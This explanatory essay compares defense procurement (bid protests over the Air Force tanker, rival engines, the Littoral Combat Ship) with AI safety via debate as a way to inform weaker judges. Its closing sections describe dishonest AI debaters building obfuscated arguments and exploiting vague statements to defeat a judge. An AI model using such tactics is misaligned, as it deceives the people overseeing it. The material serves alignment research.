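Two of the challenges that GAO did not sustain might have mattered just as much to the buyer. Officials had done little more than check that each firm's claimed fuel consumption was reasonable, although a small increase would greatly raise the cost of operating the fleet. They had also identified a weakness in Northrop's design for the boom, the rigid pipe that carries fuel to the other aircraft, but rated it a low risk to cost and schedule without documenting why. Gordon called both matters troubling. GAO lacked grounds to rule against the Air Force on either, so it suggested that officials look at them again.

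### A legal error and a bad choice

GAO did not say which tanker was better. Gordon told Congress that this judgment belonged to the Air Force, and that GAO had only checked whether the evaluation followed the rules and the request for proposals.

The fuel objective shows how different those questions can be. Perhaps a tanker that delivers much more fuel at long range is worth more to the Air Force, and the mistake was in the request, which had discouraged both firms from offering one. Or perhaps the request was right and the evaluators were too impressed by a bigger aircraft. GAO could establish that the evaluation did not match the request, but it had no way to tell which was wrong. It advised the Air Force to amend the request if the document did not adequately state what the service needed.

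A protest can therefore alert a buyer that it has misdescribed what it wants, but mainly when its evaluators depart from the description. If the evaluators had faithfully applied a foolish requirement, Boeing would have had no case on that point after the award. A firm can protest the terms of a request before bids are due, for example if those terms exclude it unnecessarily, but even then GAO gives the agency considerable discretion to decide what it needs.

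Conversely, an improper evaluation can be right that a bidder's cost estimate is too low. The Air Force had no sound basis for adding to Boeing's engineering costs, but its suspicion looks better now that Boeing has lost billions of dollars on the tanker it eventually built. Boeing built that tanker under a later offer and a different contract, so the losses do not vindicate the 2008 estimate, but they suggest that winning a protest over a cost adjustment is weak evidence that the protester's own figures are sound.

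### The second competition

GAO recommended that the Air Force reopen discussions, take revised proposals and choose again. In July 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates agreed to a new round and put John Young, who had issued the 2007 prototyping memo, in charge of the choice. But Gates called off the new round that September and left the matter to the next administration.

The new request, in 2010, left much less to judgment. It listed 372 mandatory pass-or-fail requirements. The Air Force would then compare prices, adjusted for factors such as fuel use and performance in wartime scenarios, and would consider optional features only if the adjusted prices were within 1 percent of each other. Northrop withdrew, complaining that the method favored Boeing's smaller aircraft. Airbus's parent company, EADS, bid without Northrop. Boeing won in February 2011 with an adjusted price more than 1 percent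 lower, so the Air Force did not consider the optional features. EADS decided not to protest.

The new method gave a loser's lawyers very little to attack. It was also fairer in one important way, because both firms knew exactly what would count. But the Air Force had given up most of its freedom to choose a better aircraft at a slightly higher price, so it could make much less use of its own experts' opinions about quality. The protest was probably not the only cause of the change, since officials had other reasons to want a simple contest for an aircraft based on an existing airliner.

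### What the statistics measure

Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025) gives GAO's figures for five fiscal years, which cover protests against all federal agencies.

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decided on the merits | Sustained | Sustain rate | Effectiveness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
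| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |

The sustain rate is the share of decisions on the merits that the protester wins. The effectiveness rate is the share of cases in which the protester gets some relief, either because GAO sustains the protest or because the agency voluntarily takes corrective action, such as reevaluating the proposals. GAO closed 1,737 cases in fiscal 2025, so an effectiveness rate of 52 percent means that protesters got relief in about 900 of them. GAO sustained the protest in only 53 of those. In the rest, the agency took corrective action before GAO ruled, so GAO never published a finding on whether the agency had made a mistake.

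The 2023 jump in the sustain rate came largely from one huge information technology contract that many losing firms protested at once, which shows how easily a single purchase can distort the rate. Blank Rome's *FY2023 GAO Protest Statistics* calls the increase "illusory". Even in a normal year, several cases can concern a single purchase, as Jenner & Block's *Government Contractors Obtain Relief in More Than Half of GAO Bid Protests* points out, so firms challenge materially fewer purchases than there are cases.

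Neither rate measures how often buyers err, because firms choose which awards to protest and agencies choose which protests to fight. Suppose agencies make serious mistakes in 500 of 10,000 awards. Losing firms protest 100 of those, along with 100 awards that were sound. The agencies quickly concede 80 of the flawed ones, and GAO decides the other 120 cases correctly, sustaining 20. The sustain rate is then 17 percent and the effectiveness rate 50 percent, close to the real figures, while the true error rate is 5 percent. If the agencies had made 1,000 serious mistakes and the losing firms had still protested only 100 of them, both published rates would be the same.

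Real agencies also reopen some decisions that were probably sound, because reviewing a decision can be quicker than defending it. This raises the effectiveness rate even when the agency made no error.

The most thorough study of Pentagon bid protests is *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements* (2018), which Congress ordered and Mark Arena and colleagues at RAND wrote. They analyzed protests at GAO and the Court of Federal Claims from fiscal 2008 to 2016 and interviewed officials and companies. The number of protests roughly doubled over the period, but firms still protested fewer than 0.3 percent of contracts. Small businesses filed more than half of the protests. The effectiveness rate stayed fairly stable as protests increased, which the researchers took as a sign that firms were not filing more protests without merit. That reading is reasonable, but the rate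 could also have held steady if agencies facing more protests conceded more readily.

Protests filed at GAO have fallen 39 percent since 2016, according to *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* (Bleicher, Broder and colleagues, 2025). Buyers may be making fewer mistakes, or losing bidders may be finding fewer of them or thinking it less worthwhile to complain. A count of filings can't distinguish between these explanations.

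### Delay and caution

A protest usually holds up a contract for 100 days at most, although the government shutdown in the fall of 2025 stopped GAO's work for 43 days and extended the deadlines of 249 open cases by as much as that. A successful protest can cause a much longer delay. Three years passed between the Air Force's first choice of a tanker and its second, when the aircraft it wanted to replace were already 46 years old on average. Most of that delay came from the Pentagon's decision to cancel the competition and start over, and little of it from the suspension of the contract during the protest.

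The suspension also gives some firms a reason to protest a decision they know is sound. When the incumbent loses, the agency often extends the incumbent's old contract until GAO rules. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports a widespread feeling that incumbents protest for the extra revenue, "whether true or not".

Officials told the RAND researchers that firms filed too many weak protests. The firms said that protests kept the government accountable and that they would probably bid less often without the right to protest. If so, that right helps the buyer even before anyone uses it, because it attracts bidders who would otherwise suspect that the contest was rigged.

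Companies also told RAND that skimpy or evasive debriefings provoked many protests. A firm that learns nothing from its debriefing may file a protest just so its lawyers can see the procurement record. Officials who fear a protest tend to say as little as possible, which can provoke one. In *Dispelling Fear and Loathing in Government Acquisition* (2013), Steven Maser and Fred Thompson, who studied defense source selections, propose ways to reduce this kind of mutual distrust between officials and bidders.

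The threat of a protest can also improve evaluations. An official who expects a losing bidder's lawyers to read the file has a strong reason to apply the stated criteria and record the reasons for the decision. This benefit hardly shows up in the data, because the evaluations that improve never become cases. The same fear can push officials toward whatever is easiest to defend, such as price or a pass-or-fail checklist, and protest statistics don't capture that either. Because so few awards are protested, protests probably have more effect on the awards that aren't challenged than on those that are, but nobody has measured this effect well.

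### Making some losers pay

In December 2025 Congress tried to discourage baseless protests by incumbents. Section 875 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up procedures for withholding up to 5 percent of what it pays an incumbent under a contract extended because of the firm's own protest at GAO. The firm forfeits the money only if GAO dismisses the protest for lacking any reasonable legal or factual basis, so a firm that loses on the merits should get it back (Harrison, *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA*, 2026). The provision does not cover other losing bidders, civilian agencies or protests at the Court of Federal Claims.

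The final version is milder than what some in Washington wanted. According to *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests*, an article from the law firm Wiley, the House first proposed making incumbents hand over their profits after a dismissal, and Pentagon leaders sought the power to penalize incumbents for any protest they lost. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, GAO opposed even the final version because it thought existing barriers to frivolous protests were sufficient.

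The penalty may be too small to deter the firms it is meant for. Suppose an incumbent earns an 8 percent profit on work worth $120 million a year. A suspension of 100 days brings in about $33 million of extra revenue and $2.6 million of profit. Forfeiting 5 percent of the revenue costs $1.6 million, leaving the firm $1 million ahead before legal fees. GAO can dismiss a baseless case much sooner, but that reduces the profit and the penalty in proportion. At defense firms' usual margins, the penalty would take at least half of the profit and rarely much more than all of it.

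An honest incumbent can't be sure how GAO will see its case, and might drop a good complaint to avoid the risk. Bartolanzo and Dolman, in *The 5 Percent Squeeze*, warn that the provision could disproportionately deter legitimate protests. The incumbent often knows the work best, so it may be the bidder most likely to notice errors in an evaluation.

There is no evidence yet that section 875 has changed what firms file. The fall in cases in fiscal 2025 came before it became law. The act gave the Pentagon 180 days, until about June 16, 2026, to write the rule implementing it, and Harrison was still waiting for that rule in late May. As Venable (2025) noted, the law does not specify when withholding is mandatory and when the contracting officer may choose.

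## What the buyer needs before rivalry can inform it

A bid protest can reveal that evaluators departed from their own request for proposals. It does little for a buyer who asked for the wrong thing or ran tests that couldn't distinguish good designs from bad ones. To learn from comparing rivals, the buyer has to know what to measure and how to interpret the results, and must still be free to change its order afterward.

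The buyer's skill at this determines whether a second design is worth paying for. Suppose two designs are equally likely to be the better one, the better one is worth *D* more, and a buyer who has both picks it with probability *q*. Compared with developing only one of them, chosen at random, developing both gains the buyer on average

$$\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)D - C$$

where *C* is the cost of the second design. If *D* is $1 billion and *C* is $200 million, the buyer has to be right more than 70 percent of the time to come out ahead. A buyer whose tests measure the wrong thing is right about half the time, and gets nothing for its $200 million except perhaps a lower price.

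### A test that could tell two engines apart

In 1977, after several disappointing programs, the US Air Force put all its engine development under a single propulsion office. Until then, each aircraft's program office had also managed its engine, and lessons from one engine often failed to reach the next. The new office oversaw General Electric's F110 and an improved version of Pratt & Whitney's F100, which competed to power the F-15 and F-16 in the 1980s. Both engines performed as expected and had no cost overruns. In *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, the RAND researcher Camm attributes this to competition, the office's experience, well-designed contracts, and the modest technical ambitions of both projects.

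Under the older rules, an engine had to run for 50 hours before flight tests and 150 hours before production. These tests ran the engine hot and at high power, which exposed cracks caused by rapid vibration but not the damage that builds up over years as pilots open and close the throttle. Two engines with very different working lives could both pass, so a contest based on these tests would have revealed little about durability, one of the F100's worst weaknesses.

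The accelerated mission test compresses an engine's working life into hundreds or thousands of hours on the ground. Engineers start from records of how pilots fly each kind of mission. They cut the steady cruising, which does little harm, and keep the throttle changes, the time at high temperature and the lighting of the afterburner. They repeat this cycle until the engine has undergone the equivalent of its time between overhauls, stopping to inspect it and replace damaged parts. The office expected an engine to last about half its intended life in this test before low-rate production, and all of it before full-rate production.

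Under the engine structural integrity program, engineers assumed that any part could fail, whereas designers had implicitly assumed that they could make parts that would not. The engineers identified the parts whose failure would endanger the aircraft, calculated how long a small flaw in each would take to grow into a fracture, and scheduled an inspection halfway through that time. If a flaw in a turbine disk would take 4,000 cycles to become dangerous, mechanics would inspect the disk at 2,000. The accelerated mission test then showed whether the calculations were right.

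Neither contractor wanted to apply these methods in full, because both sold spare parts and a longer-lasting engine needs fewer of them. Camm concludes that competition probably would not have overcome this resistance if the Air Force had not understood the methods itself. Rivalry did help with the price of spares, since General Electric offered technical data that would let other firms make its parts, while Pratt & Whitney strongly resisted offering such data.

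The office also had to interpret the firms' offers. It asked each firm to price a warranty on its engines, which should have indicated how much maintenance the firm expected. Pratt & Whitney at first demanded a very high price if the Air Force split its order. After Congress refused to pay, the company lowered its price to roughly match General Electric's. Its first price had apparently reflected its bargaining position more than the quality of its engine.

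Some of the most useful information came from the Navy rather than from the contest or the rival. In September 1980 a Navy F-18 crashed after a turbine disk made of the alloy René 95 failed. General Electric's test engine for the F-16 contained parts of the same alloy. The propulsion office used the Navy's data to estimate how long those parts would last, and cleared the engine to fly. When new data arrived the following May, the office stopped the flights, redid the analysis, and resumed flying within four days. The office had no formal channel for getting such information from the Navy, but its engineers knew what to ask for.

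Camm's study covers one case, in which competition and an experienced buyer were both present, so it can't establish how much each contributed. The engines were also adaptations of existing designs, which made them easier to judge than new designs would have been.

### Two warships and little to compare

The Littoral Combat Ship was supposed to be a small, fast, inexpensive warship for coastal waters. Crews would swap equipment, called mission packages, to hunt mines, submarines or surface vessels. Teams led by Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics each built a design adapted from a commercial ship, and the Navy planned to experiment with both to find out which it preferred.

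The Navy started building the first two Littoral Combat Ships while still deciding what they had to do, according to *Littoral Combat Ship and Frigate* (Francis, 2016), testimony for GAO. It soon abandoned the experiment and committed itself to more than 50 ships. Francis called this approach "buy before you fly."

The Navy did learn something about price from the rivalry. In 2009 both teams asked far more than it had expected, so it announced it would choose a single design. New offers arrived in 2010, and according to GAO's *Navy's Proposed Dual Award Acquisition Strategy for the Littoral Combat Ship Program* (2010), the Navy credited the competition with saving $1.9 billion. The Navy's breakdown of that figure also included bulk purchases of materials and lower running costs, not all of which depend on having a rival.

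The Navy then asked Congress to let it buy both designs. It estimated that this would save another $1.0 billion, partly offset by $842 million in extra costs of owning two kinds of ship. But running costs make up more than 70 percent of a ship's lifetime cost, and the Navy was estimating them mostly from other ships because it had little experience with these two. It also had not yet put any mission package through operational testing, and without one either ship could do little beyond defending itself.

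Competition between the two shipbuilders was unlikely to reveal that the mission packages were years from ready, because both ships would carry the same ones. Neither builder could win by pointing this out, and either might have lost orders if the Navy had slowed down to wait for the packages.

A reasonable argument for buying both designs was that the second would protect the Navy if the first turned out badly. On December 29, 2010, the Navy awarded each team a contract for up to ten ships. Within a year, the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) Program* (2011) listed hull cracks in the first Lockheed Martin ship and corrosion on the first ship of the other design among the issues facing Congress.

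By 2016 the differences between the designs were clearer. Lockheed Martin's could reach the required speed but had a range of 2,138 nautical miles at 14 knots, short of a requirement the Navy had already reduced to 3,500. The other design had the range but missed the required speed. The average price per ship had risen from $220 million to $478 million in 2005 dollars. An experiment with the first two ships could have revealed much of this before the Navy ordered 20 more, although the right conclusion might have been to buy neither design.

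Acting on the information had also become harder. The Congressional Research Service (2014) reported that in February 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel cut the planned fleet from 52 ships to 32 and asked the Navy for a more capable alternative. The Navy considered better ships but chose a modified version of the one it had, partly to protect its shipbuilders. In 2016 GAO argued that the Navy could run a better-informed competition for the new frigate once the designs were firm.

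The Navy expected its littoral combat ships to last 25 years. It retired two of Lockheed Martin's design, the Little Rock and the Detroit, before they were ten years old (Correll, *Navy mothballs, commissions littoral combat ships back-to-back*, 2023). The Coronado, of the other design, lasted less than nine years (Ziezulewicz, *LCS Coronado decommissioned after less than 9 years of active service*, 2022). The Fort Worth left service in July 2026 after 14 years, the last five spent almost entirely in port (Dyer, *San Diego-based USS Fort Worth decommissions after 14 years of service*, 2026), and the Navy will take it apart to keep its sister ships running (Thomas, *USS Fort Worth to be broken up to sustain remaining Freedom-class fleet*, 2026). But the Navy dropped a plan to discard the remaining ships quickly and will upgrade many of them (StrategyPage, *The Last Littoral Combat Ship*, 2026).

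### Measuring the competence of buyers

An engine office that did well and a ship program that did badly can't show how much a buyer's competence matters in general, and the Pentagon knows little about this either. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2010) examined 88 large contracts for which officials could pay more for a better proposal. They paid more than $230 million extra in total on 21 contracts, and on 18 others they turned down higher-rated proposals that would have cost over $800 million more. Officials said deciding whether a better proposal justified its price was among their hardest tasks, yet their training did not cover it. The Pentagon also didn't track whether contracts awarded this way turned out better, so its evaluators had no systematic way to learn from their mistakes.

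In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2019) measured the competence of 96 bureaus across the federal government by averaging employees' ratings of the overall quality of their work unit's output, taken from an annual survey. They matched these averages to 122,533 completed contracts for services and construction-type works from 2010 to 2015.

Simply comparing agencies' competence ratings with their contract results would have been misleading. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest ratings, but their contracts ran over time and budget more than those of the Justice Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the lowest. This is probably because more competent offices buy things that are harder to deliver. To separate cause from correlation, the researchers needed something that changed a bureau's competence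 without changing what it bought.

The researchers estimated the effect of a bureau's competence on its contracts using only the differences in competence associated with employee deaths. Bureaus that had lost a relatively young and well-paid member of staff, or any white-collar employee in the state where the contractor was working, tended to have lower competence ratings. An increase in competence of one standard deviation shortened delays by 23 percent, cut cost overruns by 29 percent, and roughly halved how often the two sides renegotiated a contract. Raising every bureau to the level of a NASA research center in Ohio, which was near the top, would save an estimated $2.6 billion a year.

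The effect was larger for complex contracts and for those that gave officials more discretion. Deaths while an office was preparing a contract did more harm than deaths after the award, which suggests that much of the damage comes from badly written requirements or poorly designed contests. Competence was not systematically related to the number of bidders, so the better offices apparently did not succeed by attracting more rivals.

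These estimates assume that deaths affect contracts only through competence as the survey measures it. But a death can also leave an office short-handed for months, and large bureaus are more likely to lose someone in any given year. About 91 percent of the contracts came from bureaus that had lost a younger, well-paid employee that year, so that part of the comparison may partly reflect bureau size. When the researchers compared each bureau with itself over time, they found no significant effect, which they attribute to ratings that barely changed. The direction of the result is plausible, but the exact percentages deserve less confidence. None of the outcomes measures whether an office chose the right bidder.

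Decarolis and colleagues also found that employees' ratings of cooperation within a unit accounted for 83 percent of the variation in its competence score, while ratings of its ability to recruit skilled people accounted for 40 percent. The pattern fits the propulsion office, whose engineers, testers and contract specialists worked together for years, though happy employees may give high marks to everything.

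### When there are too few rivals

Even an expert buyer needs rival contractors to compare. The Pentagon reported in February 2022 that the number of its aerospace and defense prime contractors had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s, and the number of its tactical missile suppliers from 13 to 3.

The Air Force's only competition to develop the Sentinel, its next nuclear missile, ended with a single bidder. Boeing and Northrop Grumman had both worked on early designs, but in July 2019 Boeing said it would not bid. It argued that Northrop had gained an unfair advantage by buying Orbital ATK, one of the two remaining makers of large solid rocket motors. Northrop won a $13.3 billion development contract in September 2020. By July 2024 the estimated cost of the whole program had risen from $77.7 billion to $140.9 billion.

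Most of the increase came from the silos, launch centers and communications rather than the missile. Boeing had long experience with the existing Minuteman system and might have priced that work more realistically. But a bidder who warned that the old silos would be expensive to reuse would have strengthened the case for keeping the Minuteman longer, and both firms could then have lost the business. A second bid would have helped the Air Force most with costs that differed between the firms. The Air Force needed engineers to inspect its silos to learn what condition they were in.

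### Can rivalry replace expertise?

There is a good argument that competition lets a buyer manage with less expertise. A sole supplier can use every surprise to reopen the contract, so the buyer needs people who can tell a real problem from an excuse. A buyer with two suppliers can instead move orders to the other one. Camm found that the Air Force needed less oversight once its engine makers had to compete, and could write looser contracts because neither firm could easily exploit them. The Air Force also got many contract changes at no extra cost.

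Competition therefore spared the propulsion office much of the work of policing its contractors. The office still had to decide that durability mattered, design a test for it, and make both firms apply methods that threatened their sales of spares. Competition also added work, because the office now had two engines to develop and test. Before full development, the Air Force spent at least $150 million more on General Electric's engine than on Pratt & Whitney's, largely to help the newcomer catch up.

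Competition also did not fully relieve the Air Force of policing its contractors. Both firms came to realize that the Air Force valued having two suppliers too much to drop either, and officials found General Electric less responsive after its early successes in competing for production orders.

### Cuts to the testing office

The Pentagon has recently cut staff for overseeing weapons tests, one of the tasks that rivals cannot take over. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 employees to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions and that the change would save more than $300 million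 a year.

The services still run their own tests, so the cut doesn't end testing. But the office had reported for years that the Littoral Combat Ship was unlikely to survive in combat, and neither the Navy nor the shipbuilders had much reason to publicize that conclusion.

The Pentagon also announced in February 2025 that it would cut its civilian workforce by 5 to 8 percent. In 2009 it had planned to expand the workforce that buys its weapons 15 percent by 2015, including more than 6,400 new contracting staff. GAO worried at the time that so many newcomers would lack the judgment to compare proposals. When two firms make the same missile, the Pentagon may need fewer people to check each firm's prices. It would still need about as many to test the missile, because a second producer working from the same drawings will reproduce any fault in the design.

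## How debate between AI systems is meant to inform a weaker judge

Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate their answers and rewarding high ratings. The ratings depend on how well people can judge the answers. Someone who can't do a backflip can still recognize one, but few people could read a long contract from an AI system and be sure that every comma was in the right place, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. When a system knows more than its rater, training rewards whatever looks right to the rater. The rater is in much the same position as the Air Force when Pratt & Whitney was its only source of information about the F100.

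In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the rater a second system that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes.

### One debate, move by move

Two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit, and a judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and training adjusts both systems to win more often. Unlike contractors, who can only sell their own products, the debaters may choose any answer, including the same one.

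Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 64. The judge can add and can test a single number, but doesn't want to test all 64. The right answer is 18. Alice, the first debater, claims 19. She must then split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong, and Bob, the second debater, points to a wrong one. Alice then has to split that half, and so on.

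| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

The judge has checked six sums and now has to test one number, 51. It is 3 times 17, so Alice loses. If she had said 18, all her counts could have been true, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to a billion takes about 30 rounds.

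Arguments in words can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first system traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version works differently. The judge only has to check which version is installed, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the program.

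A debate follows only one of the lines of argument the two sides could have taken. It is good evidence about the others only if both debaters make their strongest arguments, much as an amateur can judge from a single game which of two Go players is probably better. The judge must also be able to check the last step. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about how a coin landed is not useful if the judge never sees the coin.

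### What a weak judge could settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to estimate how far debate might expand the range of questions a judge can decide. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Doubling the length might multiply the steps by eight, for example, but the steps can't keep doubling with every added character.

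NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that the judge can check. One example is whether a large number has a factor below some limit, because a system that knows the factor can present it and the judge can check it by division. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves, because a computer can try every line of play while reusing the same memory. A written proof that the first player can win might have to answer every possible sequence of replies, which would usually make it far too long for the judge to check.

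If *H* is the judge's verdict on a question *q*, with 1 meaning "yes," the two arrangements are

$$\text{one proof: } \exists x\; H(q,x)=1 \qquad\quad \text{debate: } \exists x_1\,\forall y_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall y_2\cdots\; H(q,x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\ldots)=1$$

The first formula is true if some proof *x* convinces the judge. The second is true if Alice, who speaks first and alternates with Bob, can convince the judge whatever Bob replies. Irving and colleagues show that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer through such a debate if both debaters play optimally. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

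The comparison is a little unfair to a system without a rival, since it only lets that system submit a proof. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a judge who can question a single all-powerful system can also verify anything in PSPACE. But that method needs a precise mathematical definition of a right answer. When the standard is human judgment, which the judge can consult but nobody can write down as a formula, the theorem behind the method fails, and competition between two systems can make efficient checking possible again. This seems to be the best theoretical reason for adding a rival even when the judge can ask questions.

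All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss a winning move. For real systems, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say experiments will have to test it. Milgrom and Roberts made a similar assumption about rival firms. In debate, the judge has to understand much less of the evidence, but an honest debater still has to know where the lie is.

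The claim might also fail if judges cling to what they already believe. It might fail in training too, because two debaters that have both learned to be honest may lose the ability to catch lies, and lying could then win debates again.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

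Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. Suppose Alice says that it is prime. She splits the numbers up to its square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. A standard test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows one of her claims is false. To know which, he would have to find the factor, which is too hard for either of them. He has to guess, and if he picks the wrong range, everything Alice says about it is true and she wins. After 20 such splits, Bob's range would still contain the factor in only about one debate in a million. The same procedure exposed Alice in the debate about primes up to 64 because Bob could tell which half was wrong.

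Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work for long, since Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is hard. The physics arguments worry them more. A dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong, defends it, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

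Honest arguments are often long, so a judge can't just distrust long ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the steps in two honest arguments about physics and already had around 30 in each. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it. Whether or not the argument is honest, one debater says that it holds and the other says that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Spot checks don't help much either. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks ten at random will find it about one time in a hundred.

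The problem arises partly because experts often know things from experience that they can't turn into an argument for a layperson. After four decades of building spy satellites, Lockheed Martin may have been sure that nobody could deliver what Boeing promised at Boeing's price, without being able to say which part of the work Boeing had underestimated.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust only what that debater could have verified with its own resources. Debate then settles only the questions in the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may use random numbers. This is not much more than a single system could establish by presenting a proof.

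### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to one bad step, and the judge looks only at that step. In this method, called doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't have to grow with the length of the argument.

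People disagree, so Alice has to predict their judgments as probabilities. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out one study because of its methods. She estimates that three quarters of human raters would call it clearly flawed. If Bob disputes her estimate, the raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters.

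The number of judgments needed for this grows with the square of *K*, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these estimates. If no estimate is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K*δ. The method saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps.

The proof assumes that the debaters can predict human judgment very accurately and that the whole argument is short enough to write down. For a large program, Alice would have to document in advance why every part works. The proof also assumes that human judgment, though variable, is the right standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when people are wrong about some questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite a later theoretical result by Voudouris and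 colleagues that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, though a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if Bob can always find the error, the judge of a computation with *s* elementary logical operations needs to read at most about log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a billion operations that is 33 bits: 30 for the location of the disputed operation and three for its two inputs and its output. But this result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments.

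### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, Alice (the prover) breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob (the estimator) gives the probability that each is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses if she is wrong. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a human judges the last one.

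Suppose Alice offers four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 75 percent chance of being true. Considering a single round alone, Alice can pick a subclaim and say that 75 percent is too low. She gains 25 points if the subclaim is true, which happens three times out of four, and loses 75 if it is false. Her obfuscation no longer works because she can't find the flaw either, so on average she gains nothing.

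This creates a difficulty for honest arguments. If Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and give each a 99 percent chance of being right. He has denied her conclusion completely while being only one percentage point off on each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, a stable argument satisfies

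$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number ρ. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. Compare a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn it, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If each study has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an 8 percent chance of changing.

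The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. An honest Bob can still avoid losing to false arguments, stable or not, so the protocol errs toward rejecting true arguments rather than accepting false ones. Mathematical proofs are a natural example of unstable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters submit proofs in a form that a computer can check.

The guarantee applies on average, not to every debate. It also requires an honest Alice to know the answers to all her subclaims. Bob's work should be comparable to Alice's, but the bound on it grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so each round can have only a few. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but constructing it the way the proof does requires already having the right answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. An early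 version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The three researchers who found and fixed the error are now coauthors of the paper.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even debaters who are honest and follow the rules of the task can do harm by disclosing information through the transcript that they shouldn't.

### How AI debaters differ from rival firms

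Weapons buyers often struggle to find two capable firms, but an AI developer can get a second debater by copying the first. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same trained network for both sides so that neither is too strong for the other to refute.

Unlike rival contractors, each debater reads and answers everything the other says. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing its answer. This would make it easy for a debater to discover an opponent's deliberate lie, though not necessarily easy to prove it to the judge.

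Unlike a contractor, an AI debater can also be copied. In the physics debates, dishonest debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of the AI system when it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and because the copy has no record of the later debate, it can't adjust its answers to fit.

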